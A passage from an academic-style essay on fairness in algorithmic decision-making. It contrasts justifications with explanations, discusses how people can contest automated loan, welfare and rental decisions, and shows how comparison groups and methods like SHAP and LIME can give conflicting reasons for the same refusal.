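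Models seldom directly use the features that make a decision correct. They use proxies, which are variables that tend to correlate with those features. Muralidharan and Savulescu cite a health-care algorithm, studied by Obermeyer and colleagues in 2019, that allocated help to patients by their expected medical spending. Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same expected spending, so the algorithm underestimated their need. To judge the algorithm, even someone who could see exactly how it predicted spending would still have to decide whether help ought to go to the patients with the greatest need or to those who would benefit most.

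This is true, but the example also supports transparency. Because critics knew that the algorithm predicted spending, they could ask whether spending was a good stand-in for need. An explanation can't settle which standard is right, but it may show that an organisation has been using a questionable substitute for that standard.

Muralidharan and Savulescu's main case is about Dave, a patient with late-stage cancer and a few months to live. Chemotherapy and radiotherapy might give him a few more years, but they would cause nausea, loss of appetite and mouth ulcers. Dave comes from a culture centred on food and sees little point in living if he can't enjoy sharing food with his community. Palliative care suits him better, although he doesn't see this clearly. His doctor, Susan, leans towards chemotherapy. An AI system recommends palliative care, partly because of Dave's ethnic group.

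If Susan and Dave learn only how the system reached its recommendation, they learn that it used his ethnicity. They might reject the advice because of that and choose the wrong treatment. A justification would instead remind Susan that eating matters more to Dave than to most patients, which she had overlooked even though she had entered his background in the notes herself. Susan needs this reason for the treatment, which differs from how the system reached its recommendation.

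To show how a system might supply justifications, Muralidharan and Savulescu imagine a second model, trained on the relevant subject matter and on moral philosophy, that writes an argument for whatever a black box recommends. The argument need not match how the black box reached its recommendation. They consider the objection that such arguments serve no real purpose. If one system is right 99% of the time and gives no arguments, and another is right 80% of the time and gives them, people should surely follow the first whenever the two disagree. Muralidharan and Savulescu reply that an argument can bring out a decisive fact about the case at hand, which may show that it is one of the 1% of cases the first system gets wrong.

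The second system will be wrong about twenty times in every hundred, and it will produce arguments for those answers too. Muralidharan and Savulescu expect these arguments to contain a false premise or a faulty inference, since nobody can soundly justify a wrong decision. They rely on an expert user to spot the flaw, though they admit that people may fall for a plausible argument. *Accountable Artificial Intelligence* makes a weaker case for relying on experts, and argues that public officials can't catch badly performing models without transparency and an explanation of the underlying logic. A loan applicant, who isn't an expert in credit, would be less able to spot a mistake than either the expert user or the official.

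Their boldest claim is about challenging decisions. They argue that whether a decision is correct depends on the facts and the standards, and that how the algorithm reached it changes neither. So the system's use of his ethnicity gives Dave no basis for a challenge, because palliative care is still best for him.

*Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* (Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2024) describes a case that is harder to treat this way. A lender refuses everyone who isn't continuously employed, and its rules count people as continuously employed only if they have had no career breaks. A woman who took parental leave asks for a loan. A feature attribution would show her that career breaks counted against her. If she sees the rules, she can object that they penalise people for taking parental leave. Muralidharan and Savulescu could answer that she is disputing a standard, and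 that an honest justification would have stated the same standard. That answer works only if the lender's software applies the standard the lender states.

The claim to have covered every reason for transparency is also open to doubt. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* collects others from the literature, including self-advocacy, legitimacy, autonomy and shared decision-making. Self-advocacy, Vredenburgh's reason, overlaps with planning and challenge, but she asks for the rule itself as well as the main reasons behind it.

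Savulescu defends a milder position in *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026), which argues that an explanation is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust. People have taken paracetamol for decades because they trust the trials and the regulators, although researchers still don't fully understand how it works. Understanding can also destroy trust. For example, Babic and colleagues imagine a simple, readable algorithm that allocates donated organs by legitimate factors, except that it cuts a patient's chances by a tenth if he drives a red sports car.

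Patients would be better off having read this algorithm, even though transparency doesn't guarantee trust. The algorithm doesn't deserve their trust, and they would not have learned that from a letter that cited only the legitimate factors.

### One bank, two standards

Muralidharan and Savulescu raise the problem of hidden bias themselves, using the case of a bank loan. Sam, who is Black, applies with a credit score of 680, and the bank refuses him. The justification is that his score is below 720 and his income falls within a certain bracket. But the bank typically refuses similar white applicants only when their scores fall to about 660. Either standard would be reasonable if the bank applied it to everyone, since banks differ in how much risk they accept.

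The banker reads one file at a time. A minimum credit score of 720 seems sensible to her when she reads Sam's, so she agrees with the refusal, but 660 seems just as sensible when she reads a white applicant's. She may not remember the justification she accepted last week, and so may not notice that a white applicant with 680 would have got the loan. Each justification is reasonable by itself, and the bias is visible only when someone compares them.

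Muralidharan and Savulescu agree that using this algorithm would be procedurally unjust, but they deny that transparency is the remedy. They propose regular audits to check whether the bank's justifications are consistent with one another, and openness about training data and validation methods. An explanation of why the bank refused Sam would not reveal the double standard either, because it too concerns a single case.

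They think it would not help either to read the whole model and find race in it. Past injustice has affected people's savings, investments and credit records in ways that no bank can fully measure, so race may improve a forecast of repayment even after the model has taken account of everything else on file. They argue that if likelihood of repayment is a fair criterion, a procedurally fair algorithm may use race, although the resulting pattern of loans may still be unjust. The survey by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues suggests that many people would reject that conclusion.

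The proposal for audits is sound but incomplete. If 100 Black and 100 white applicants have similar incomes and scores between 660 and 720, and the bank refuses all the Black applicants and accepts all the white ones, an auditor who compares the files will quickly find the pattern.

But comparing justifications is a weaker test than comparing outcomes. Suppose the software never mentions 720 and instead cites whatever is least favourable in each refused file, such as a recent move or a new employer. White applicants with recent moves still get loans, but nobody writes justifications for approvals, so the auditor could read every refusal letter without finding a contradiction. She would do better to compare who got loans, or to submit the same file twice with only the race changed.

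The second of these tests requires access to the model but not reading its code, so Muralidharan and Savulescu could accept it. But then testing the system's behaviour uncovers the bias, and the justifications contribute little. Such tests also find only the differences that someone thinks to test for. An auditor of the organ algorithm would compare patients by race, sex and age, but would have no reason to ask what cars they drove. Someone who read the algorithm would immediately see the rule about sports cars.

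Muralidharan and Savulescu also reply that fairness depends on the decision-maker's procedure, whatever the algorithm does. In a variant of the case, a banker refuses Shyam, an Indian applicant with a score of 680, because the bank requires 700 of everyone. It later emerges that the algorithm's threshold for Indian applicants was 710, but by chance none of them had scored between 700 and 710. Muralidharan and Savulescu see no unfairness in the banker's decisions. If an Indian applicant had scored 705, the banker could have noticed that the algorithm's recommendation to refuse didn't fit the bank's stated standard and overruled it.

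This works only if the banker checks the recommendation. Tsoukiàs observed that human decision-makers usually follow automatic recommendations, and a banker who did so without checking would refuse the applicant who scored 705. The bank would then be fair to Indian applicants only if none of them scored in the same range.

### Whose agreement counts

Tajouri and colleagues consider justification from the recipient's point of view. They draw on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who studied how people coordinate through reasoned discussion, and the legal theorist Chaïm Perelman, who judged an argument by whether its audience comes to accept it. They set out four models, each of which can be used to explain or to justify a decision. The table illustrates the models with invented examples about the loan applicant.

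| Model | To explain, the bank might say or do this | To justify, the bank might say or do this |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | "We trained the model on past borrowers, and it estimated your risk of default at 0.8." | "The model meets the accepted statistical standards for credit scoring." |
| Norm-oriented | "We left marital status out of the model in order to comply with the law." | "This refusal complies with the rules on responsible lending." |
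| Expressive | "Our managers chose 0.6 because they wanted to limit the bank's losses." | "Like you, we don't want you to have a debt you can't repay." |
| Communicative | An officer answers her questions until she understands how the bank reached its decision. | She and the officer exchange arguments about whether the refusal is right. |

A technical justification often fails because a layperson can't follow it. In the norm-oriented model, an explanation has to report the norms that actually shaped the system, while a justification may cite a norm that nobody had in mind when designing it, as long as the system complies. In the expressive model, an explanation reports the designers' actual motives, and a justification appeals to values the recipient shares. Those motives and values may differ, as the two invented statements about the bank's motives show.

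Tajouri and colleagues consider the communicative model particularly strong when the two sides have different interests. In one of their examples, a system tells an applicant that, according to financial experts, people with more than two recent defaults are likely to default again. He answers that his defaults came from a short-term health problem and that he has paid on time since. The system responds that the generalisation may not hold for him and offers a review. Neither side had to list every exception beforehand, which avoids the main difficulty with formal norms.

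Unlike Henin and Le Métayer, Tajouri and colleagues say a justification doesn't need an outside norm. In their view, justifying a decision means seeking the recipient's agreement through argument, and a norm may not secure that agreement. They give the example of rejected applicants to French universities, who mostly accept that the admissions system is legal but object that it fails to reward merit.

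The dispute is partly about what "outside" means. A bank's credit policy is outside its software but not outside the bank. Dignum and colleagues allow justifications to appeal to an organisation's internal norms as well as to external ones. But if the bank can write the norm, and rewrite it when a refusal is awkward, citing it does very little to justify the refusal. Henin and Le Métayer's requirement protects a standard that the party under challenge can't adjust to fit the case.

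Agreement can't replace that protection, because a person may accept a justification that isn't sound. A justification is sound if its facts are true and it cites a defensible standard that covers the case. A kind and fluent letter may lead the applicant to accept a refusal based on a false record, and she may still be furious after receiving a sound justification. Tajouri and colleagues want reasons that a person could endorse through reasoned deliberation even when the result goes against her, not merely reasons that persuade her. But she can deliberate only about what the bank chooses to tell her.

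They still identify something that a purely norm-based view misses. Someone can't respond to a sound justification if it is given in terms she can't follow or ignores her actual complaint. A sound justification makes the refusal defensible, but treating her fairly also involves addressing her objection.

### Designing a justification

Kolářová and Schmude (2026), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, discuss what an organisation should tell people. They use "justifications" to mean accounts of the norms and values that guide the use of a system. They distinguish these from texts that rationalise individual outputs, such as those Muralidharan and Savulescu's second model would generate.

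Proponents make three claims for giving people a justification. The first is that people treat automated systems as if they had purposes, so they want to know why a result is right as well as how it came about. The second is that knowing an institution's aims helps people decide whether to accept or contest a result, and how to contest it. The third is that having to state those aims encourages everyone who builds or runs a system to consider whether they could answer for their choices.

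This approach can still work when the model is a black box. Citing the legal scholar Katherine Strandburg, Kolářová and Schmude note that the decision to use machine learning, and the criteria a system evaluates, are fully explainable even when the model is not. The bank can explain why it predicts default, why it uses a model to do so, and why it refuses people at 0.6, even if it cannot say in plain language how a thousand decision trees produced a score of 0.8.

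Kolářová and Schmude propose that a justification should state norms and values, present more than one point of view, invite challenge, and suit the relationship between the institution and the person. Their example is a system that the Austrian employment agency, AMS, planned to use to rate jobseekers' chances of finding work. Counsellors would have used the ratings to decide what support to offer, but the plan came to a halt in 2020. Kolářová and Schmude designed two information sheets for jobseekers. One gives arguments for and against the view that misclassification could harm the people the system rates. The other lists the ethical principles that the institution says guided the system's development.

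The sheet with arguments on both sides is more useful than the list of principles, because a jobseeker can take the case against the system to a meeting with her counsellor. A list of principles is easy to write, and few people would disagree with it. Kolářová and Schmude suggest another sheet on whether the system meets its principles in practice. Without that sheet, the list could describe an unfair system as easily as a fair one. They also warn that a justification not grounded in explanations can be tuned to please its reader while the system discriminates.

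### When the stated reason is a pretext

That warning leads to the strongest objection to relying on justification. Tajouri and colleagues describe a company whose software rejects every job candidate who lives outside one affluent neighbourhood. The company says it prefers to hire people who live nearby, to support the local economy and strengthen community ties. This reason sounds public-spirited but may conceal a wish to exclude people from poorer or more ethnically diverse areas.

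A stated reason can also be false without anyone meaning to deceive. *Specification languages for computational laws versus basic legal principles* (2025) considers the possibility that an agency's stated reasons are disconnected from how the software that applies the law works. Someone who argues from the text of the law then has to guess what the software did, and she may be right about the statute without addressing the step that produced her result.

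Babic and colleagues answer with a comparison to the courts. An American federal appeals judge normally accepts the trial court's findings of fact and asks whether the trial judge made legal errors and gave sound reasons. The appeals judge doesn't try to discover what actually motivated the trial judge, and lawyers accept that several lines of reasoning can lead to the same result. *Justifiability and AI* therefore offers only normative reasons, which make a decision right, and leaves aside motivating reasons, which actually produced it. It argues that methods such as LIME and SHAP are meant to provide motivating reasons but ordinarily fail to do so. Muralidharan and Savulescu likewise point out that people don't try to read the minds of human decision-makers, but ask whether the stated reasons are reasonable, consistently applied, and in line with the decisions.

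The difficulty of reading minds is a better excuse for a judge than for a bank. Judges commonly publish their reasons, so lawyers can hold them to the same reasons in the next case, whereas a bank's letter goes to one customer. A bank can also easily rerun its model on the same case with one fact changed, which nobody can do with a trial judge. Since that test can show whether race or address changed the result, the bank has little excuse for not running it.

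A pretext may even be sound. Suppose a loan officer decides to refuse the applicant because he dislikes her accent, then works out that the repayments would take €540 of her €900 a month and writes that down as the reason. The refusal is probably correct, but he would have refused her even if she had earned three times as much. She has the same kind of complaint as someone whose file wrongly included a stranger's default but who would have been refused anyway. A sound justification is enough to make the outcome right, but for the process to be fair, that justification must also have influenced the decision, so that the decision could have been different if it had not applied.

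One way to test whether a stated reason controls a decision is to apply it to other people. If the company rejects a candidate from a poor street 500 metres away but interviews one from the far side of the affluent neighbourhood, three kilometres away, then living nearby is not its rule. A rejected candidate can't run this test with only the company's letter. She also needs to know where the software draws its line or where the successful candidates live, and both are facts about how the company actually decides. So if people are owed a justification they can test, they are also owed some of the explanation that Muralidharan and Savulescu hoped to do without.

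It helps if the organisation records its reasons before it makes decisions. *Record Sufficiency* observes that nobody can contest a rule, an input or an authority that was never recorded. If the bank writes down why it chose 0.6 before it refuses anyone, it can't later invent a reason to fit a particular applicant. The applicant can compare the bank's letter with that record, and an auditor can compare both with the model's behaviour.

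The bank also needs a motive to give an adequate justification. In *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*, Binns defines one party as accountable to another if it must justify its conduct to the other and may face a sanction if the other finds the justification inadequate. If the applicant can only tell the bank that she is unconvinced, the bank loses nothing by giving her a bad justification.

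## The case that fairness depends on a real power to contest

The applicant is better off if someone at the bank has to consider her objection and can approve the loan when she is right. People who base fairness on this power think a decision process is fair when a sound challenge can change the result. They think the bank owes her information only because she needs it to make the challenge.

Two invented banks show why the view is attractive. The first sends every refused applicant her file, the model and a page of reasons, but hears no appeals. The second sends one line: "We can't offer you this loan, but call this number if you think we are wrong." The officer who answers hasn't seen the applicant's score. He goes through her file with her, accepts a hospital letter about her illness, and approves the loan. The second bank treats her more fairly even though the first tells her far more,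 and she learns what she needs to know during the call.

But the word "only" is too strong. Vredenburgh's point about planning still holds, since someone who will never appeal can use the bank's rules to decide whether to apply now or wait. The view is more plausible as a claim about what makes a particular refusal fair than as a claim about everything a bank should tell people.

In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue for an individual right to challenge decisions made with AI. They model it on due process, the legal safeguards that protect Americans when the state threatens to take something from them. The right would supplement rules for whole systems, which most American proposals relied on at the time. Kaminski and Urban call contestation without an explanation meaningless, so they treat information as a necessary part of a larger procedure.

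Many organisations endorse contestability without agreeing on what it is. In 2019 the Australian government proposed eight ethical principles for AI, one of which was that people should have an efficient way to challenge an algorithm that affects them. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, read the 116 published responses and analysed the 65 that mentioned appeals, redress or similar ideas. Some respondents valued contestability for its own sake, as a democratic right, and others as a means to accountability, fairness or autonomy. This disagreement matters in practice because an organisation that sees contestability as just one way to serve another principle might offer an explanation instead of an appeal.

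Most respondents had in mind the existing procedures for human decisions, in which the organisation reviews the decision first and then an outside body does, such as an ombudsman or a court. Most responses came from universities and companies, so they are better evidence of what institutions expect from an appeal than of what refused applicants want.

### The parts of a working challenge

To challenge a decision effectively, a person needs to know that the organisation used a score, and what grounds and data it relied on. They need a way to submit evidence to a reviewer who did not rely on the same score and has the authority to reverse the decision. They also need a reply that gives reasons, and the organisation needs to correct the system when errors recur.

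People may never challenge a decision if they are not told that software helped make it. A job candidate screened out by software may assume that a recruiter read her CV and preferred someone else. When a bank refuses a loan, its letter should also mention the score, because an applicant who knows that a model counted her defaults will look for a different mistake than if she thinks an officer considered her whole history.

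If the bank gives her neither grounds nor data, she has to guess, and she may send proof of her income when the problem is a stranger's default on her record. If it gives her grounds without data, she may learn that "recent defaults" counted against her but never discover that one of them isn't hers.

Finding the stranger's default won't help her if the bank's website accepts only new applications. She needs a way to send documents and to raise facts the model has no input for. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* recommends this for government systems. If the law grants a disability benefit for medical necessity, a claimant should be able to prove necessity with factors the software left out, because otherwise the software's inputs would replace the legal test.

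Her letter should then go to someone who did not rely on the 0.8. The officer who signed the refusal has already accepted that score, and if he sees it again before he reads the hospital letter, he may take the letter for an excuse. A colleague could read the file and the letter and write down a provisional view before looking at the score. Alfrink, Keller and colleagues (2022), in *Contestable AI by Design*, a framework drawn from a review of academic papers, warn that a person at the end of an automated process may offer little protection if he can use only the information the system gave him. They also accept that human reviewers may be biased and do worse than the software, and recommend comparing the two. The bank could check how many borrowers approved by reviewers later defaulted.

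A reviewer who can only pass on comments cannot change a decision, however sympathetic they are. Alfrink and colleagues say reviewers need both the authority and the ability to change earlier decisions. The standard of evidence an applicant should have to meet is a separate question, but no evidence will be enough if the bank's software prevents an officer from overriding a score above 0.6.

The bank also owes her a reply to her argument. It might write: "We removed the default, and your score fell to 0.65. We considered the hospital letter but still refuse, because the repayments would take 60% of your income." She can check those claims and take them to an ombudsman, which she couldn't do if the bank just repeated its first letter. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) describes a related failure, in which people can appeal but there are no clear criteria for success. A reviewer can then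 accept an argument from one person and reject the same argument from another.

A person with a complaint must get through all six of these parts in turn, so small failures multiply. If each part worked for 90% of the people who reached it, only 53% of those with a sound complaint would get a proper answer.

The last part, correcting the system, protects people who never complain. Suppose the bank's name-matching software has put strangers' defaults into 200 files. If ten people challenge their records and win, the other 190 files are still wrong, and the software will keep making the same mistake.

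Australia had a similar problem with an algorithm that averaged people's yearly income to find welfare debts. Lyons and colleagues recount that the government was legally required to prove a debt, but it sent letters pressing people to prove that they owed nothing. People could appeal to a tribunal, which overturned some debts because of faults in the system. The government kept using the system, and many people never contested their notices. It took a class action for the government to concede that the system was unlawful and agree to refund payments. Lyons and colleagues conclude that appeals should be the last line of defence. The case also refutes any version of the view based only on individual results, because the process was unfair even though some people's challenges changed their results.

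### Explanations without evidence

Stewart argues that research and regulation have focused on telling people the reasons for a decision and neglected their inability to check those reasons. An applicant told that her credit history is insufficient may understand why she was refused, but she still can't verify her data, compare her treatment with that of similar applicants, or test whether a correction would change the result.

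To see whether this matters in practice, Stewart collected 168 legal and regulatory cases about algorithmic decisions from 19 countries between 2012 and 2025, and recorded how much evidence the challengers obtained, how well the organisation had explained itself, and who won. A win could be a judgment, an injunction, a regulator's formal finding or a settlement of at least $50,000. Among the 120 cases that had ended, challengers with at least some evidence won 101 of 109, and those with none won 1 of 11. For challengers with evidence, the success rate stayed between 92% and 94% regardless of the quality of the explanation. The four challengers who had detailed explanations but no evidence all lost.

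The pattern fits the argument but supports it only weakly. Lawyers avoid cases they can't prove, and a strong case may both win and persuade a judge to order disclosure. Stewart acknowledges this and makes no causal claim. One person did all the coding, and the paper's tables disagree slightly about the number of lost cases. The coding rules also produce part of the pattern, because in borderline cases Stewart recorded partial access to evidence if the challengers could make specific, testable claims about the system, and people who can do that are more likely to win anyway.

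The cases are more useful as a reminder that access to evidence may not be enough. Stewart codes the challengers in six cases against online platforms as having had full access to evidence, and they lost all six. Stewart attributes these losses to the American statute that shields platforms from liability for what their users post, although the Supreme Court decided one of the six, *Twitter v. Taamneh*, on other grounds. Either way, the law did not recognise the claims, so more information about the algorithms would not have helped.

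### Four things a person might dispute

The information someone needs depends on what she disputes. The Australian respondents wanted people to be able to challenge a system's design, its training data and its decision rules, as well as a single output. The table lists four kinds of challenge the loan applicant might make.

| What she disputes | What she might say | What she needs to know |
|---|---|---|
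| The data | "One of these defaults belongs to another woman." | Which entries the model used, and where the bank got them |
| The model | "Your model overstates the risk for people whose defaults came from an illness." | How the score changes when the inputs change, and how often the model is wrong about similar borrowers |
| The rule or threshold | "Refusing at 0.6 is too strict for such a small loan." | The threshold, the bank's reasons for it, and what a different one would cost |
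| The use of a score at all | "You should judge me on my own circumstances, without statistics about other people." | That the bank used a score, why it adopted one, what alternatives it considered, and how much the officer adds |

A challenge to the data is the easiest to settle, because a document can prove the error and the bank can correct one file without affecting anyone else.

Stewart proposes a right to test the model so that people can challenge it. Someone who was refused could change the inputs to a copy of the system and see the new scores, without seeing the model's internal workings. In Stewart's invented example, hiring software gives Maria, who is 58, a score of 0.42 when she needs 0.60. She changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011 and the score rises to 0.71. The employer would then have to justify the difference. A counterfactual explanation could have told her that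 another qualification would have been enough, which might be true but would have hidden the effect of her graduation year. It matters that Maria chooses which changes to test, because an employer choosing which ones to report can leave out the awkward ones.

A loan officer who can delete a false default probably lacks the authority to move the threshold from 0.6 to 0.85, and if he moved it for one applicant, he would treat her differently from everyone else with her score. To challenge the threshold, she has to take her argument to the managers who set it, or to a regulator who can overrule them. If a bank sends every complaint to a loan officer, applicants can therefore contest its data but not its rules.

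To dispute the use of a score at all, people need to know about choices the bank made before it received their applications. *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Yurrita, Balayn and Gadiraju, 2023) proposes explanations that cover the choices people made in building and adopting a system, and their reasons. A bank might ordinarily describe its training data as the records of 50,000 past customers. In a process-centric explanation, it would also explain why it chose those records, whom they leave out, what harm that might cause, and why its managers preferred an accurate model that nobody can interpret to a simpler one. These explanations are meant for the people affected by the decisions and their lawyers. If the applicant learned that the bank had never compared the model with its own loan officers, she would have an argument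 against using it.

The proposal sets out a vision, and nobody has yet shown in a trial that such explanations help people win challenges. Developers may also not notice that they are making a choice. For example, a data scientist who discards unusual records as errors may remove much of a minority group, see this as routine cleaning and not document it. Freedom of information laws won't fill the gap because they cover only information that public authorities already hold, as an article on Verfassungsblog points out.

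### What people say they would need

For *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability* (2025), Yurrita, Verma and colleagues interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes for short stays. A third knew little about AI, a third knew a moderate amount and a third knew a lot. Sixteen had rented out homes in the Netherlands or Spain. The interview scenario came from Amsterdam, which had planned to use a model to help officials decide which reports of illegal holiday rentals to investigate.

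Each participant read an invented letter from their own city. The letter said they had rented out their home illegally, gave a first warning, mentioned a penalty of up to €21,750, and allowed six weeks to object by phone. The interviewers then showed them an information sheet about the system's purpose, data and model. The sheet included a simulated SHAP explanation, in which the street code added 3.87 to the risk and the entry on whether the report was anonymous added 2.5.

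All the participants first wanted to know why the system had picked them out, and the SHAP list didn't satisfy them. One asked whether the city meant that they had broken the rules or only that they probably had, and added, "Don't give me these numbers." The complaint is reasonable, because a homeowner can respond to a claim that she let her flat without a licence on 3 May but not to 3.87 points for living in a particular street.

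The other information people wanted depended on their situation and on what they could do with it. When they imagined having a licence, they could simply show it. Some began to question the system itself only when they imagined never having rented out the home, which is much harder to prove. Participants who knew little about AI mostly had no interest in how the model worked. Those who knew more asked about its data, and those with experience of fairness in AI also wanted to question how the developers had built the model. This suggests that few people would ask for a process-centric explanation at the start of a dispute, though their advisers might.

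Participants generally wanted a human reviewer, and many wanted help from an independent third party who understood both the law and the technology. Yurrita Semperena (2025), in *Understanding Decision Subjects' Needs and Perceptions Towards Contestable AI Systems*, therefore describes contesting a decision as cooperative work. In an experiment reported in the same dissertation, the option to appeal made a procedure seem fairer, but an appeal could have that effect without changing any decision.

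Everyone interviewed had a university degree, and none had received a real letter, because Amsterdam had not put the system into use. People with less education and a real penalty to pay may well need more help than these participants asked for.

*Two Means to an End Goal* reports interviews with 14 experts on AI regulation from European universities and public institutions. In sessions of about 90 minutes, the experts sorted 40 cards describing ways to explain or contest decisions, discussed a real system, and commented on a map of the academic literature. The system was a model that CAF, the French family benefits agency, uses to predict welfare fraud. It covers 13 million households, and the agency flags about 100,000 of them a year for detailed investigation. The experts advised both the agency and a fictional woman whom the model had flagged.

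One expert thought the woman "doesn't stand a chance", because the indicators in the model worked against people like her and she could hardly change them. Several thought explanations and appeals would achieve little for individuals until someone addressed the policy behind the system. If the agency had followed all its rules, the woman might have no error to point to in her own case. An account of whom the model flags overall could still support a challenge to the system, so the experts distinguished contesting a pattern of decisions from contesting one decision.

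They also distinguished courts, which most knew much better, from other channels such as mediators and ombudspersons. When they sorted the cards, they often grouped the methods of explanation together but split the methods of contestation into several groups, such as appeals, audits and legal remedies. All of them worked in Europe, and the card exercise took only half an hour, so the study is better evidence of how specialists think about appeals than of which appeals work.

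### Who does the work of contesting

Even a well-designed appeal takes time and effort from someone the system may have wronged. The participants in the rental study agreed that correcting an AI system's mistakes was not their responsibility, and a few wanted compensation for their time. This is a good reason not to rely on appeals alone, but abolishing them would leave the person with the false record to live with it.

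An organisation can do much of the work itself by checking decisions before anyone complains. One participant suggested that the city contact homeowners to discuss the case before issuing any warning. Alfrink and colleagues describe a safeguard in which a second automated system, outside the organisation's control, processes the same cases and flags disagreements for a person to review. The bank could start more simply by comparing dates of birth before it adds a default to anyone's file.

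Appeals also favour people with money, education and time. In Stewart's cases, government agencies and public interest organisations obtained evidence in all 85 of their concluded cases, whereas some challengers with ordinary private lawyers obtained none. This inequality can also harm people who don't appeal. Alfrink and colleagues suggest using appeals as feedback to improve a system, but if well-off customers make most of the appeals, the bank will mostly learn about errors that affect them. It should therefore also review a random sample of all refusals, contested or not. When an appeal exposes a fault, the bank should find and correct every file with the same fault.

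Collective complaints are another remedy. Participants in the rental study preferred to sort out their own cases individually but thought they could challenge the system itself more effectively together. *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* calls for recognising group rights to contest AI systems. A group can pay for an expert and notice recurring errors. But its members first have to find one another, and people with the same error in their files have no reason to know they share it. Publishing anonymised appeal decisions would help them find out. Individual appeals are still useful because a group complaint is better suited to a bad threshold or a biased model than to a single wrong entry.

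Review costs money, and one of the experts feared that an agency that did it properly would be "submerged" by requests. If one in ten of the 100,000 households that CAF flags each year objected, and each review took two hours, the agency would need 20,000 hours of work a year, or about a dozen full-time staff. That seems affordable for an agency that deals with 13 million households. Private companies also handle disputes on a large scale, and Kaminski and Urban use the American system for disputed credit card charges as one of their models. If a system makes so many mistakes that an organisation can't afford to review them, the organisation has overestimated what automation saves. Yurrita and colleagues accept that an agency may have to stop using AI if it can't give people a proper hearing.

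Disclosure may also help people cheat. Stewart would limit each refused person to 50 tests of the model, which would stop anyone from mapping all of it. But 50 tests are more than enough to find a single threshold. If an applicant knows that a bank's minimum income lies between €0 and €4,000, she can halve the range with each test and find the figure to within a euro in twelve tests. Asking for payslips is the bank's real protection. If she then raises her income to the minimum, she has met the condition honestly.

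Fraud detection is harder, because the people under investigation may control the facts that the model relies on. Someone who learns that the model looks for several claims from one address can use different addresses. For such systems, Stewart would let only licensed representatives run the tests. Alfrink and colleagues suggest that trusted outside bodies inspect the confidential material when someone contests a decision. The person would have to rely on someone else to examine the evidence, but she could still get a wrong decision reversed.

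## The case that explanations of scores are too indeterminate to secure fairness

Stewart's right to test a model matters partly because it lets the applicant, rather than the bank, choose which questions to ask. Sceptics about explanation see the choice of question as the main problem, because they think a score usually has no single correct explanation. Several explanations can be true at once and point to different reasons, and the bank decides which one the applicant sees.

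### One scorecard, two main reasons

The difficulty arises even when the model is fully disclosed. Suppose a lender adds up points for three inputs and approves anyone with at least 90. Higher scores are better here, unlike the risk scores in the earlier examples. An applicant gets 40 points for income, 25 for repayment history and 10 for the age of her accounts. Her total is 75, so the lender refuses her. The lender has to compare her points with somebody else's to say which input was the main reason.

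| | Income | Repayment history | Account age | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant | 40 | 25 | 10 | 75 |
| Average of applicants just above the pass mark | 43 | 40 | 9 | 92 |
| Average of all applicants | 58 | 30 | 12 | 100 |

Compared with people who only just passed, she is 15 points short on repayment history and 3 short on income, so history is the main reason. It is equally correct to calculate that she is 18 points short on income and 5 short on history compared with all applicants, which makes income the main reason.

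American lenders must give reasons when they refuse credit, and the official commentary on the rule, Regulation B, appears to accept both comparisons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Comment for 1002.9* describes two methods of selecting reasons. A lender may identify the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for people at or slightly above the pass mark, or furthest below the average for all applicants. It may also use any other method that produces results substantially similar to either. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so its letter could list only "income" or "repayment history".

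This lender could avoid the problem by listing both. But according to the commentary, more than four reasons are unlikely to help an applicant, and a lender whose model has 200 inputs has to leave most of them out. The comparison group may then determine which four the applicant sees.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue for comparing a refused applicant with people who barely qualified. They are the best guide to why the lender refused her when it approved others, which the notice has to explain, and to where she fell short, which it should show. By this argument, repayment history is the better answer. Others have used a different comparison. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022) sets out a procedure that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo designed for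 such notices. It allows several comparison profiles, but as Shanklin and colleagues point out, its illustration uses someone at the favourable 75th percentile on every input.

Comparing refused applicants only with people near the pass mark narrows the choice of comparison group but still leaves more than one option. In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) trained a model on simulated credit records and refused the riskiest 20% of applicants. In each of five runs, they explained 400 refusals by comparing each refused person with 50 applicants who had only just passed. They picked the 50 either at random from everyone in that narrow band or by taking those whose records the model sorted most like the refused person's. Switching groups changed the leading reason for 32% of refusals.

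One simulated applicant had an account at least 90 days overdue and was using 53% of the available credit limit. The randomly chosen comparison group also used 53% on average, and only about half had any late payments, so the overdue account was the leading reason. In the comparison group with similar records, everyone had a late payment but average credit use was 27%, so revolving credit became the leading reason. Sudjianto and Burakov chose this case because the change was unusually large.

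When the same applicant was compared with the random group, the second reason was the age of the credit file, although the oldest account had been open for more than 24 years. Sudjianto and Burakov had built their data so that a short history reduced the risk for people who used a lot of their credit. A notice listing "age of accounts" would have described the model accurately but confused the applicant.

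### Why explanation methods disagree

Different methods can also give different reasons for the same refusal, because each measures something different about the model. At Bank B, SHAP gave the applicant's low income a share of 0.2, and the counterfactual explanation was that an income of €3,000 would have been enough. But LIME gives income no weight if it uses only altered copies with incomes between €600 and €1,200, because no change within that range affects the score.

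Krishna and colleagues named this the disagreement problem in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). They interviewed data scientists, measured how often popular methods disagreed, and found that practitioners had no principled way to choose between the results. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, they compared six methods on four benchmarks. The median rank correlation between methods widely treated as interchangeable was below 0.5, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship.

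More recent work on credit data finds the same problem. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), SHAP and LIME shared eight of their ten highest-ranked inputs for the model as a whole, but the order differed. LIME ranked home ownership first, while SHAP ranked it eleventh. Averaging the two lists would only produce a third ranking that neither method supports. In *XALIGN* (2026), two ways of calculating SHAP values did not fully agree even on the direction of age's effect.

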